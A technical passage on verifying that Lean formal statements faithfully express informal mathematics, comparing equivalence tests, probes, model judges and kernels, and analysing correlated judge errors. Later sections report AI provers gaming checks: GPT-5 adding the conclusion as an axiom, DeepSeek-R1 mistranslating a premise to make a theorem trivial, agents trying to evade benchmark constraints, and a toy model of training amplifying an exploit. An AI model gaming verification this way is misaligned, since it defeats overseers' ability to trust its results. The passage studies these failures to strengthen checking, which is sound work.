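If someone leaves `2 < n` out of Goldbach's conjecture, a program that tries small even numbers will find that 0 is not the sum of two primes. Lean's `plausible` tactic generates such test cases. `goldbach_weak` passes every such test because it holds for every number.

When a problem has exactly one right answer, a program can check its formal statement by trying several answers. If Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the statement must be wrong. Lin and colleagues ran this test on 626 such problems, and it flagged 1.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's translations of them. The test cannot detect a statement that expresses a different question but still allows only one answer.

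### Proving equivalence to a trusted version

Benchmarks often come with a reference formalization that people have checked. Requiring a new translation to match the reference word for word would be too strict, and so would requiring definitional equality. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemantEq* that definitional equality does not match x + y = z with y + x = z.

A better test is whether each statement implies the other. This theorem derives Google DeepMind's version of Goldbach's conjecture from Kudryashov's, which appears as the hypothesis `K`:

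```lean
theorem goldbach_from_kudryashov
    (K : ∀ n : ℕ, Even n → 2 < n →
      ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q = n)
    (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) (hn_even : Even n) :
    ∃ (p : ℕ) (q : ℕ), Prime p ∧ Prime q ∧ n = p + q := by
  obtain ⟨p, q, hp, hq, h⟩ := K n hn_even hn
  exact ⟨p, q, hp.prime, hq.prime, h.symm⟩
```

The proof of the other direction is just as short, and neither depends on the conjecture having been proved. `goldbach_weak` fails the test because, although it follows from Goldbach's conjecture, deriving the conjecture from it would mean solving the open problem.

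**Why unrestricted proofs are not enough.** Any two theorems that Lean can prove imply each other. Li and colleagues give the example of "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational":

```lean
example : Nat.Prime 5 → Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) :=
  fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two

example : Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) → Nat.Prime 5 :=
  fun _ => Nat.prime_five
```

The underscore marks an assumption that the proof does not use. Each proof takes its conclusion directly from Mathlib. The same would happen if somebody proved Goldbach's conjecture. `goldbach_weak` already has a proof, so the two statements would then imply each other, and an unrestricted test would count them as equivalent. A stronger prover makes this problem worse because it can prove more statements outright.

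**BEq+.** One remedy is to allow only simple proofs. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, present BEq+, which uses fixed proof strategies and no language model. An earlier test, BEq, used a model with 20 billion parameters. To check one direction, BEq+ gives Lean statement A as a theorem, with `sorry` as its proof, and tries to prove statement B in three ways:

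1. The tactic `exact?` looks for a one-step proof of B. The result counts only if the proof uses A.
2. Lean tries to match A's conclusion to B's. If this works, it has to prove A's hypotheses from B's, along with any small differences between the conclusions. It may use only four tactics, which handle basic logic, simplification with arithmetic, algebraic identities and library search.
3. Lean tries to establish A's conclusion as an intermediate fact, and then to derive B from it with a similar set of tactics.

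BEq+ accepts the pair if it succeeds in both directions.

**ProofNetVerif.** Poiroux and colleagues built ProofNetVerif to measure how well such tests work, using their own evaluations of model translations. Each of its 3,752 entries contains an informal statement, a reference formalization, a model's formalization and a human label. The model's formalization is faithful in 1,142 entries.

When BEq+ accepted a pair, it was right 98.0% of the time, but it accepted only 48.3% of the faithful translations. The acceptance rate for faithful translations fell from 62.5% for the shortest third of the reference statements to 29.6% for the longest third, probably because longer statements have more parts to match. A simpler version that uses only the first of the three strategies accepted no pairs wrongly and accepted 30.9% of the faithful translations.

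BEq+ is more useful for ranking translators than for judging single statements. Across 65 combinations of models and methods, its scores had a 0.97 correlation with human scores. But its absolute scores are too low. For the best GPT-4o setup, BEq+ accepted 23.4% of the translations, while people judged 45.1% correct.

The false acceptances show that even simple tactics can equate statements with different content. In one pair, the reference theorem is that if one whole number divides another among the Gaussian integers (numbers of the form x + yi with whole x and y), it also does so among the ordinary integers. The model's version is only that if a divides b, then a divides b. BEq+ accepted the pair because its simplification tactic could prove the two statements equivalent.

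**What a failed proof means.** When BEq+ rejects a pair, the statements may differ, the search may have stopped too early, or the proof may need a step that BEq+ does not try. Two statements can also be equivalent only because of a deep theorem. A rejection is therefore weaker evidence of an error than a proof of the negation.

More computing time does not solve this. Li and colleagues increased the computing time of their own search 8.9-fold and proved at most three more of the 407 equivalent pairs. Many of the missing proofs require constructing a new object, which their search never does.

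SemantEq, a test by Li and colleagues, limits the steps a proof may use to derive one statement from the other. The proof may rearrange the logic, rewrite with an equation or equivalence from the library, change variables, or weaken the statement in certain ways. A program checks whether the finished proof term follows these rules and uses the other statement. It also reruns the proof without that statement and rejects the proof if it still succeeds.

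Li and colleagues compared this with BEq+ on 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif's test split. They also reviewed the labels and changed 102 of them from equivalent to non-equivalent:

| Test | Original labels: acceptances that were right | Original labels: equivalent pairs found | Revised labels: acceptances that were right | Revised labels: equivalent pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEq+ | 96.6% | 48.8% | 95.8% | 61.8% |
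| SemantEq's search | 100% | 51.4% | 100% | 65.6% |

On 100 non-equivalent pairs chosen to test these weaknesses, BEq+ accepted 54 as equivalent and SemantEq accepted none. Half of the pairs came from ProofNetVerif, including all ten that BEq+ was known to get wrong. The other half combined real statements with extra or unrelated claims that are easy to prove. The result therefore does not measure how often BEq+ makes such mistakes in practice.

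The program can also audit proofs that a language model writes. When GPT-5.6 Sol was free to use any proof, it proved both directions for 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs, and the audit rejected all 45. When the model was prompted to write faithful proofs, the audit accepted its proofs for 330 of 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 266 for SemantEq's own search.

Most of the 104 pairs were considered for relabelling because SemantEq had not accepted them. People made every final decision, but this selection favoured SemantEq's verdicts, so the perfect record on these pairs is less impressive than it looks.

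### Scoring similarity instead of proving equivalence

*ASSESS* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores how similar two formal statements are instead of requiring a proof. The program turns each statement into a tree, in which an operation such as `+` branches into the things it applies to. The distance d between two trees is the smallest number of nodes one must insert, delete or relabel to turn one into the other. If the larger tree has m nodes, the similarity is 1 − d/m.

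This score would penalize the harmless difference between a + b and b + a. The program therefore sets the two statements equal and searches for valid rewriting steps that bring the two trees closer. If the search proves them equal, the score is 1.

Seven experts labelled 1,247 pairs from miniF2F and ProofNet for the test. The similarity score classified 70.16% of the miniF2F pairs and 67.31% of the ProofNet pairs correctly, against 59.45% and 60.34% for BEq. But 614 of the 831 miniF2F pairs were equivalent, so a program that accepted everything would have been right 73.9% of the time. Liu and colleagues also chose the cutoff for each dataset using the test pairs, which makes the results look better than they would on new data.

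BEq accepted five non-equivalent pairs across both datasets, while the similarity score accepted 150. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that a statement is correct, but a graded score is still useful for finding nearly correct statements that a person can repair.

Relying on a reference is risky because the reference can be wrong, as in one of the paper's own examples. The source is an inequality about sums whose terms are numbered from 1 to n. The reference numbers them from 0 and uses these numbers as weights, while the model's version correctly adds 1 to each weight. The pair scored 0.81, and Liu and colleagues count this as a false acceptance because the two statements differ. A single numerical test would have caught the error, since for n = 1 the reference reduces to (a₀b₀)² ≤ 0, which is false when a₀ and b₀ are both 1.

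### Checking that known consequences follow

A formal theorem should be usable wherever people would use the original. *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2026) tests this by replacing a theorem in an existing Lean project with a model's version and recompiling the later theorems that depend on it. If the task is to prove a + b = b + a and the model proves a + b = a + b instead, the model's theorem compiles, but later proofs that need to swap the order fail.

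`goldbach_hundred`, the earlier theorem that 100 is the sum of two primes, can serve as such a test. Its proof applies `goldbach` to the number 100. If someone replaces the statement of `goldbach` with that of `goldbach_weak`, the proof no longer compiles because nothing establishes that the second number is prime. The test depends on keeping the original proof, since a prover that could write a new one would use 3 + 97, and the theorem would still compile after the change.

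Kim and colleagues collected 2,206 theorems from five Lean projects, with an average of 41 dependent theorems each. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote theorems that compiled in 80.3% of cases, but all the dependent theorems still compiled in only 38.9%.

The difference between these figures does not come only from wrong meanings. Kudryashov's correct version of Goldbach's conjecture would also break `goldbach_hundred`, because its two assumptions are in the opposite order. A statement stronger than intended can pass, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that passing is evidence, not a guarantee.

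*SHADOWBENCH* (2026) generates the tests instead of taking them from a project. A language model receives a trusted formal statement and writes weaker statements, called shadows, that follow from it.

### Probes from the informal statement

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, derive consequences from the informal statement, so they don't need a trusted formal version. Their method has five steps:

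1. Fixed rules alter the informal statement, for example by swapping two quantifiers or dropping a hypothesis.
2. A language model writes probes, which are claims that should follow from either the original or the altered version, but not both.
3. A model translates the probes into Lean, and the method discards any that do not compile.
4. Lean has 30 seconds per query to establish whether the formal statement implies a probe or follows from it.
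5. A program compares the results with the expected ones and calculates a score from 0 to 1. The method accepts a statement at 0.93 or above, rejects it below 0.78, and sends anything in between to a person.

In one example, the informal theorem says that a continuous function on a closed interval is uniformly continuous. The formal version left out "closed". A probe about the function 1/x on the open interval from 0 to 1 exposed the mistake, because that function is continuous there but not uniformly continuous.

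The test set, DriftBench, consists of 2,183 pairs according to the abstract, although the paper's breakdown by subject adds up to 2,132. Fixed rules produced the errors in it. These are the detection rates at a false-positive rate of about 3% (2% for type-checking):

| Method | Altered statements detected |
|---|---|
| probes aimed at particular errors | 89.6% |
| general probes | 83.2% |
| model judge | 63.3% |
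| back-translation | 58.9% |
| checking whether automation can prove the statement | 41.2% |
| type-checking | 11.4% |

The abstract gives 41.2% for type-checking, but the results table lists that figure for the automated proof attempt. The targeted probes were weakest on errors in types, such as using natural numbers instead of real numbers, and detected 66% of them.

Mohammad and Sheikh count a formal statement as faithful if Lean with Mathlib can prove it equivalent to an acceptable formalization. This definition has the same flaw as the unrestricted equivalence test. One of their examples is the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set reaches a maximum. In a wrong version, for every y in the set there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivial because x can be y. Lean can prove both, so the definition counts the wrong version as faithful. The method can tell them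 apart only because its proof search is too weak to prove everything that is true.

**The assumptions behind the theorems.** The paper's first theorem says that if each random probe independently has a chance α of exposing a given error, the chance that k probes all miss it is at most (1 − α)ᵏ. This assumes that Lean always finds a proof when one exists. Mohammad and Sheikh estimate that their search misses about 7% of the proofs it should find, and they correct for this by adding 0.07 to the failure probability for each probe. With their default of 32 probes, the correction is 2.24. A probability can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that setting.

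A second theorem shows that enough probes can distinguish faithful translations from unfaithful ones with high probability. It assumes that each probe has at least some fixed chance of exposing any unfaithful translation the model might produce, which excludes the hardest cases. In one case the paper describes, a model took a theorem about groups and stated it for monoids, a more general kind of structure. The probes cannot detect this error because they all gave the expected result.

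The four kinds of artificial error in DriftBench are realistic, since they accounted for 94% of the errors that people found in a sample of 400 model translations. But a rule that changes one thing in a correct statement may produce errors that are easier to detect than a model's own.

A second test used 384 real model translations that two experts had labelled. The method's agreement with the experts was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, compared with 0.58 for model judges and 0.81 between the two experts. So the method's advantage over model judges probably carries over to real errors, but the paper gives no detection rate for those errors to compare with 89.6%.

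### Combining three kinds of check

Mei and Douglas combine semantic, numerical and vacuity checks to build a Lean version of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work from the US standards agency NIST. A formula passes only if none of the checks finds a fault:

- The semantic check uses language models, once to compare the Lean statement with the source directly and once through back-translation.
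- The numerical check converts the Lean statement into a calculation, samples points and compares the two sides of the formula. It does not work for definitions, limits or infinite sums.
- The vacuity check looks for trivial proofs and for proofs that work with any conclusion.

They also tested the method on other collections, including ProofNet and statements from the *Beyond Compilation* study. The table shows how many of the statements that each method accepted were labelled incorrect, and how many statements labelled correct it flagged:

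| Dataset | Incorrect among accepted: three checks | Incorrect among accepted: GPT-5.5 alone | Correct but flagged: three checks | Correct but flagged: GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mathematical functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| *Beyond Compilation* | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The first row overstates the method's performance, because 76 of the 289 incorrect formulas in that dataset were errors of a kind that its numerical or vacuity check had already found. Labelling errors partly explain the high share of flagged statements in the second row. Experts reviewed 93 flagged statements from *Beyond Compilation* that were labelled correct and found real defects in 58.

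Mei and Douglas do not report how many errors each check caught alone, but their totals allow a partial count. It includes statements labelled incorrect and those in which the experts found defects:

| Dataset | Caught only by the semantic check | Missed by the semantic check but caught by another |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Compilation* | at least 71 | 34 |
| ProofNet | at least 102 | 3 |

At least 32 of the 34 came from the numerical check, so the vacuity check added at most two. On 621 research-level statements from six Lean projects, neither check found a defect that the semantic check had missed.

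Most of the 34 were errors in the source, not in the translation. One textbook statement says that a bound holds for every suitable function f, and its Lean translation is correct. The numerical check tried f(z) = eᶻ, for which the statement requires a constant C with |z| ≤ C|z|² near zero, but no such constant exists. Every model judge in the comparison had accepted the statement.

The vacuity check caught few problems that the other checks missed, partly because its main test needs a finished proof, which the *Beyond Compilation* and ProofNet statements lack. It also flagged none of the 20 formulas that Mei and Douglas had deliberately given impossible hypotheses, while the semantic check flagged all 20.

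A mechanical test found one error that every other method missed. A formula describes the zeros of the Fresnel integral in order of increasing absolute value, but the Lean version ordered them by real part. Some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero can come first, and the hypotheses contradict each other. The model judges accepted the statement, and its proof compiled.

The project also found errors in the reference library itself. One printed formula equates a sum with a function, but at a test point the sum is 1.5982 and the function is 0.3972. The library's editors confirmed and corrected this misprint and two others.

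## Model reviewers and kernel verification compared

Suppose that someone presents a proof of `goldbach_weak` as a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. The kernel accepts the proof, a good reviewer rejects the statement, and both are right, because they judge different things:

| | Kernel | Model reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | whether a proof term proves a formal statement | whether a formal statement makes the same claim as an informal one |
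| Guarantee | the statement follows from the axioms, unless the proof exploits a bug | none for a single statement, only an error rate measured on similar ones |
| Repeatability | same file and version, same verdict | can vary between runs, and depends on the model, prompt and threshold |
| Cost | processor time, usually small | one or more model calls per statement |
| Source of errors | a fault in the code, which particular terms trigger | misreadings of ordinary statements |
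| Remedy | fix the code and keep the example as a test | change the prompt or model and measure again |

Kernel checking takes few resources compared with finding the proof. According to the Lean Kernel Arena, a checker called kiota checks all of Mathlib in 36.8 minutes, or roughly 8 milliseconds per theorem. Reviewing statements also takes few resources, but more thorough tests of meaning take more. In Mohammad and Sheikh's comparison, a model judge needed twice the resources of type-checking, and their targeted probes needed 26 times the resources. Choosing each probe based on earlier results reduced this to 8 times, with almost the same detection rate.

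Developers can trace a kernel error to its cause. The faulty kernel accepted the Collatz "disproof" every time, so developers could find the bug, fix it and keep the example as a test.

A model reviewer's error is harder to remove than a kernel's. If the reviewer overlooks what `HasSum` requires, its developers can add a warning to the prompt, but the warning may not help with other library conventions and may make the reviewer reject more good statements. To find out, they have to measure again how often it accepts bad statements and how often it rejects good ones.

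A reviewer is needed to check that the formal theorem matches the informal statement, because the informal statement is not part of the kernel's input. The kernel is still needed to check the proof, because one bad step is enough to invalidate it and a reviewer may miss that step. A reviewer may also flag valid steps. If it wrongly flagged one valid step in 1,000, a proof with 10 million steps would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

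### Grading informal proofs with Lean's help

Mathematicians still write most proofs in ordinary language, which a kernel cannot check directly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, use Lean to help a language model grade such proofs. The system has to decide whether a proof is correct and, if not, which step contains the first error. It works in five stages:

1. A model splits the proof into small steps and records the assumptions and the goal before and after each one.
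2. It marks the steps that look suspicious and turns them into separate claims, such as "this equation follows from those two".
3. A model translates each claim into Lean, and a semantic gate, which is also a model, scores the translation. If the score is too low, the translator tries again.
4. A prover tries to prove the claim, or its negation if the step looks wrong. A failed attempt counts as inconclusive.
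5. The system combines the evidence and reports the first step that it considers wrong.

The gate's score is √(P × C) × H. P measures how well the hypotheses match the original claim, C measures how well the conclusion matches it, and H averages five other ratings, including whether an implication has the right direction. All of these run from 0 to 1. A translation that keeps only half of the hypotheses but is otherwise perfect scores about 0.71.

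In one example, a proof derives a = 4/3 from the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14. Lean proves that a is not 4/3, so the step is wrong. The paper then states that the correct value is 4/5, but the solution is 8/5. This error doesn't affect the Lean proof, which shows only that 4/3 is wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 350 competition-level proofs written by GPT-4o and labelled by mathematics PhD students. These are the results with GPT-5.4 as the underlying model. An exact answer identifies the first wrong step, or passes a correct proof:

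| Setup | Exact answer | Right about whether the proof is correct |
|---|---|---|
| the model reads the whole proof | 72.3% | 88.3% |
| small steps, no formal evidence | 73.4% | 88.0% |
| formal evidence, gate loosened or off | 70.9% | 86.3% |
| full system | 81.4% | 93.7% |

Without the gate, results were worse with formal evidence than with none. A Lean proof of a mistranslated claim can make a wrong step look correct or a correct step look wrong. The experiment also relaxed a second confidence threshold, so the gate may not account for the whole difference.

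The gate is unreliable at catching unfaithful translations. Wang and colleagues had two experts review 135 translations. The gate had accepted 105 of the 115 faithful ones, but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. Because most of the translations were faithful to begin with, 89% of those it accepted were faithful.

Formal evidence mainly helped the system accept correct proofs. The system rejected 14 of the 153 correct proofs, down from 33. It accepted eight of the 197 incorrect proofs, the same number as the model alone.

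The full FaithSieve system used about 125,000 tokens per problem (a token is a word or part of a word), 137 times as many as a single reading by the model. To test whether the extra computing alone explained the gain, the researchers had a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, vote 241 times on each of 200 problems from another benchmark. This used about as much computing as running FaithSieve with the same model. The most common vote was right on 51.0% of the problems, compared with 51.6% for a single vote and 61.0% for FaithSieve. Repeating a review only averages out errors that vary from one run to the next, and on 54 problems all 241 votes were wrong.

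### A certificate that depends on a judge

*MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes a problem in ordinary language and tries to produce both an answer and a machine-checked proof of it. One model solves the problem, and another writes a Lean statement that includes the answer. If the statement compiles, a judge compares it with the original problem, and a rejected statement goes back for another attempt. A prover then tries to prove the accepted statement, and SafeVerify checks that the proof is complete and that the statement has not changed. If the proof fails, a judge decides whether to redo the mathematics or only repair the Lean code.

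The paper calls the result a "soft certificate". Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but only the judge's verdict connects that statement to the original problem.

With four different models as the problem solver, Magenta produced a checked proof and the right answer for all 93 problems from three recent competitions. To measure what the judge contributes, Leang and colleagues also ran a version that accepted the first statement that compiled. These are the results on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers:

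| | With the judge | Without the judge |
|---|---|---|
| problems with a checked proof | 19 | 11 |
| of these, right answer | 19 | 6 |
| of these, wrong answer | 0 | 5 (45.5%) |

Both versions solved fewer problems than in the main experiment, probably because of a limit on translation attempts. The translator used here needed about 120 attempts to cover the whole set.

All five wrong answers came with valid Lean proofs, so the formal statements must have been unfaithful. Removing the judge also reduced the number of proofs, even though every statement that compiled then went to the prover. Many bad translations are false and so cannot be proved, and the version without the judge never retried them. Part of the judge's benefit therefore comes from the extra attempts that a rejection triggers.

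The table shows no failures in 19 cases, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15%. The test also counts only wrong answers, so it misses an unfaithful statement that happens to contain the right answer.

### When the judge and the kernel disagree

For *ProofPatch*, Che and colleagues collected formal evidence on the statements their model judge had reviewed. In 47 cases, Lean had refuted the statement or shown that its hypotheses contradicted each other. The judge rejected 40 of these. In five of the other seven, the human label matched Lean's result. Human reviewers had labelled the remaining two, both translations of the same textbook exercise, as faithful. Both are false for n = 0, which the reference version excludes.

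A refutation should therefore override a reviewer's approval, at least until somebody has worked out whether the translation or the source is at fault. But such evidence is rare. It flagged only eight of the graduate-level statements, a tenth as many as the judge did, and seven of those eight flags were correct. Adding the evidence to the judge's prompt left the judge's accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.0%.

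### How many unfaithful statements get through

The share of accepted statements that are wrong, like the share of rejections that are right, depends on how many statements were wrong before the review. With e again for the unfaithful share of compiled statements, m for the false acceptance rate and f for the false rejection rate, it is

em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f)).

Audits of the *Beyond Compilation* agent give a realistic value for e. Reviewers found that 54 of its 67 rejected translations were unfaithful, as were about 4% of a sample of the 131 accepted ones. At these rates, about 60 of the 198 translations, or 30%, were unfaithful.

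The other two values come from Mohammad and Sheikh's detection rates, 89.6% for targeted probes and 63.3% for a model judge, each with a false rejection rate of 3.0%. For 1,000 compiled statements, 300 of them unfaithful, this gives:

| Test | Unfaithful, accepted | Faithful, accepted | Unfaithful share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| model judge | 110 | 679 | 14.0% |
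| targeted probes | 31 | 679 | 4.4% |

The calculation is only an illustration, because it combines the 30% from an agent's own mistakes with detection rates from DriftBench's artificial errors.

Stricter model judges can also do better than 14%. The two that Zhang and colleagues used let through only the 4% mentioned above, but they rejected about 9% of the agent's faithful translations, three times the rate assumed in the table. The 4% is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5% to 12%.

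### A second reviewer and a second kernel

Suppose that a project adds a second judge with the same error rates and accepts a statement only if both judges do. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss an unfaithful statement is m². If the errors have correlation ρ, it is m² + ρm(1 − m). A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the judges always fail together. For the same 1,000 statements:

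| Reviewers | Unfaithful, accepted | Faithful, accepted | Unfaithful share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| one judge | 110 | 679 | 14.0% |
| two judges, independent errors | 40 | 659 | 5.8% |
| two judges, correlation 0.56 | 79 | 670 | 10.6% |
| two judges, identical errors | 110 | 679 | 14.0% |

The value 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which models chose the better of two answers to a prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Correlations may be different for Lean statements, but the little evidence from Lean is no more encouraging. In Lin and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.7 Flash accepted every unfaithful statement that GPT-6 Astra missed.

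A standard formula turns such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges with average correlation ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The three models above are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also tested five smaller open-weight models with two prompts each, which gave ten judges. The average correlation between these judges was only 0.21, but together they were still equivalent to only about 3.5 independent judges.

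In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%.

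Choosing more varied models helps only if they are also accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that large and small models shared few errors, so mixing them raised the effective number of judges to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three strongest models alone reached 93.3%.

Adding a different kind of test may help more than adding another model judge. If the targeted probes and the model judge made independent errors, using both would reduce the unfaithful share to 1.7% in the example above. Their errors may not be fully independent, because a language model also writes the probes.

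When two kernels disagree about a proof, and neither has run out of time or met a feature it doesn't support, at least one contains a fault that a programmer can trace. Kernels can also share faults, but people can partly judge that risk from the kernels' code and history. For example, lean4lean derives from the official kernel. Nobody can predict which errors two language models will both miss by reading their weights, so the only way to find out is to test the models on labelled statements.

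In the Collatz case, it also took a term built to exploit both kernels to make them both fail, whereas model reviewers can fail together on ordinary statements, as they did with `HasSum`.

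## Provers that exploit weaknesses in the check

Most of the error rates given so far come from ordinary mistakes, such as a translator misreading a sentence. They may not apply to a prover that makes thousands of attempts, or that earns money, rank or training reward for each proof that passes the check.

### Many attempts at a hard problem

Suppose that a check accepts every correct proof and one in 1,000 incorrect ones, and that a prover makes independent attempts at a problem it can't solve. The chance that at least one of k attempts passes is 1 − 0.999ᵏ:

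| Attempts | Chance that a bad proof passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

Now suppose that some attempts are correct and the prover stops at the first one the check accepts. The earlier formula for the unfaithful share of accepted statements also gives the chance that this proof is wrong. With a false acceptance rate of one in 1,000 and no false rejections, the result depends on how hard the problem is:

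| Correct attempts | Chance that the accepted proof is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.0% |

So a check that works well on homework can be nearly useless on open problems, even though the check itself is no worse.

This calculation fits model reviewers better than kernels. A kernel's false acceptance rate for ordinary errors is practically zero, so repeating attempts blindly doesn't help a prover unless one of them hits a bug. In the test by Mohammad and Sheikh, the model judge missed 36.7% of the altered statements and the targeted probes missed 10.4%. If a translator made five unfaithful attempts and the errors were independent, the judge would accept at least one 90% of the time, and the probes would do so 42% of the time. The real figures would probably be lower, because a translator often repeats the same mistake.

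Training goes further than search, because it changes which attempts the prover makes. Imagine a prover that tries an exploit in one of every 1,000 attempts and works honestly in the rest. The exploit always passes, while honest work passes one time in 100. After each round, training makes the prover choose between the two in proportion to their share of the passes:

| Training rounds | Attempts that use the exploit |
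|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 90.9% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Real training is more gradual, and it can't reinforce an exploit that the prover never tries. But a single exploit can still dominate a prover's results, as it did for the prover Gittis described, whose miniF2F score jumped to 99.83% through one tactic bug.

### Do models cheat when asked to prove something?

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 would mistranslate a problem to get a proof accepted. It used 303 logic problems in English, 203 from the FOLIO collection and 100 from Multi-LogiEval. The model states each problem's premises as Lean axioms and its conclusion as a theorem, then tries to prove the theorem or its negation. If it can prove neither, it can answer "uncertain".

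Listing the axioms helps little here, because every premise is an axiom. A model could add the conclusion as another axiom and prove the theorem in a single step. Kim and colleagues define gaming as an error, intentional or not, that lets a proof succeed when it would have failed under a faithful translation.

Each model attempted every problem three times in each of four conditions, with up to three tries to fix code that did not compile:

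- **Baseline:** the model chooses the answer and writes the translation and proof together.
- **Directed:** the prompt specifies the answer to prove, "true" in one run and "false" in another. The model can report failure.
- **Nudged:** the same, with a hint that a literal translation may not be enough and no example of reporting failure.
- **Two-stage:** one request produces the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` as the proof. A second request asks for the proof and forbids any change to the translation.

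The table adds up the runs in which Lean accepted a proof of the wrong answer:

| Condition | Runs per model | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | 909 | 25 (2.8%) | 27 (3.0%) |
| directed | 1,818 | 49 (2.7%) | 55 (3.0%) |
| nudged | 1,818 | 73 (4.0%) | 61 (3.4%) |
| two-stage | 909 | 127 (14.0%) | 111 (12.2%) |

Telling the models what to prove did not make them prove wrong answers more often, and the hint had a small effect. Instead, they gave up and reported failure in 40% to 76% of the directed and nudged runs.

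Many of the wrong answers had innocent causes. A model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, examined 124 wrong answers from the first three conditions and found the translation faithful in 95. Some problems were faulty, including seven in FOLIO with contradictory premises, from which Lean can prove anything. The hint seemed to make unfaithful translations more common. They accounted for about 35% of the wrong answers in the nudged condition (17 cases) and 16% in the other two combined (12 cases), but these counts are small.

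Running each problem in both directions provided another test. If a model proves both "true" and "false" from consistent premises, at least one translation must be wrong. On FOLIO, excluding faulty problems, at most four such cases remained in any condition. The result on Multi-LogiEval was less clear, as the judge attributed 27 errors to unfaithful translation and 33 to the problems themselves. Kim and colleagues conclude that neither model systematically gamed the task when it wrote both the translation and the proof.

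Separating translation from proof did not eliminate unfaithfulness. In 107 of its 909 two-stage runs, GPT-5 added axioms to a translation that was supposed to stay fixed. The judge examined 105 of these cases, and in 59 the new axiom was the conclusion itself. On problems where GPT-5 did this in only some runs, the runs with added axioms took more tries (2.06 on average, against 1.31), so it probably added them after failing to prove the theorem without them.

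DeepSeek-R1 made its errors in the first stage and almost never changed the axioms in the second. In one problem, a premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion says that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a further fact linking Tokyo to those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it referred to the last summer Olympics instead of Tokyo, which made it identical to the conclusion. It had written in its reasoning that this translation would make the theorem trivial.

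GPT-5 translated the same premise correctly, found that the conclusion did not follow, and added the conclusion as an axiom. Lean accepted the resulting proof, but GPT-5 answered "uncertain" because the axiom was not legitimate.

A program can catch GPT-5's additions by comparing the two stages, much as Comparator compares a submission with a challenge file. DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation can be found only by checking against the English, and the model judge missed it. Separating the stages is useful because it exposes one kind of unfaithfulness, but the first stage still needs its own review.

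The study gives weaker evidence about provers selected for passing the check. Its two models date from 2025, were not rewarded for passing, and had only a few tries per problem. The main results also rest on just 29 unfaithful translations that led to wrong answers, and other unfaithful translations may have led to correct answers.

### Attempts by agents and contestants

*FormalQualBench* is a Lean benchmark of theorems at the level of mathematics PhD qualifying exams. Each problem is a small file with the necessary definitions and one unproved theorem. Coding agents reportedly tried to get around the benchmark's constraints, and Comparator caught them. The benchmark supplies the statements, so an agent can cheat only in the proof, where Comparator is strongest. We can't tell from the attempts it caught whether others succeeded.

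In a contest called zk.golf, the weakness was in the specification instead. The security company zkSecurity opened the contest on July 2, 2026. Contestants designed circuits for zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. A circuit here is a set of equations that encodes a computation, and the goal was to write the smallest one for a given task, measured by the number of variables and constraints. Each entry needed a Lean proof that the circuit met the organizers' specification, and zkSecurity checked these proofs with Comparator.

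In *zk.golf*, which announced the contest, Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen (2026) argued that language models can do this work unsupervised because they cannot get an invalid proof past the theorem prover. In an earlier trial, a model had sometimes proposed an invalid optimization, failed to prove it correct, and gone back to a sound approach. They acknowledged that a specification can contain bugs, but considered it much easier to review than an optimized circuit.

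Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen had also foreseen one loophole. A circuit is sound if it never lets anyone prove a false claim, so the simplest sound circuit is one that nobody can satisfy, because it can't be used to prove anything. The contest therefore also required completeness, meaning that the circuit must work for every valid input. They believed that a circuit was right exactly when it met both requirements.

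A team called QED Audit took over the leaderboard through a loophole and published an explanation. The required theorems had the form "if P, then Q", and the team apparently arranged for P to be false, which makes such a theorem vacuously true.

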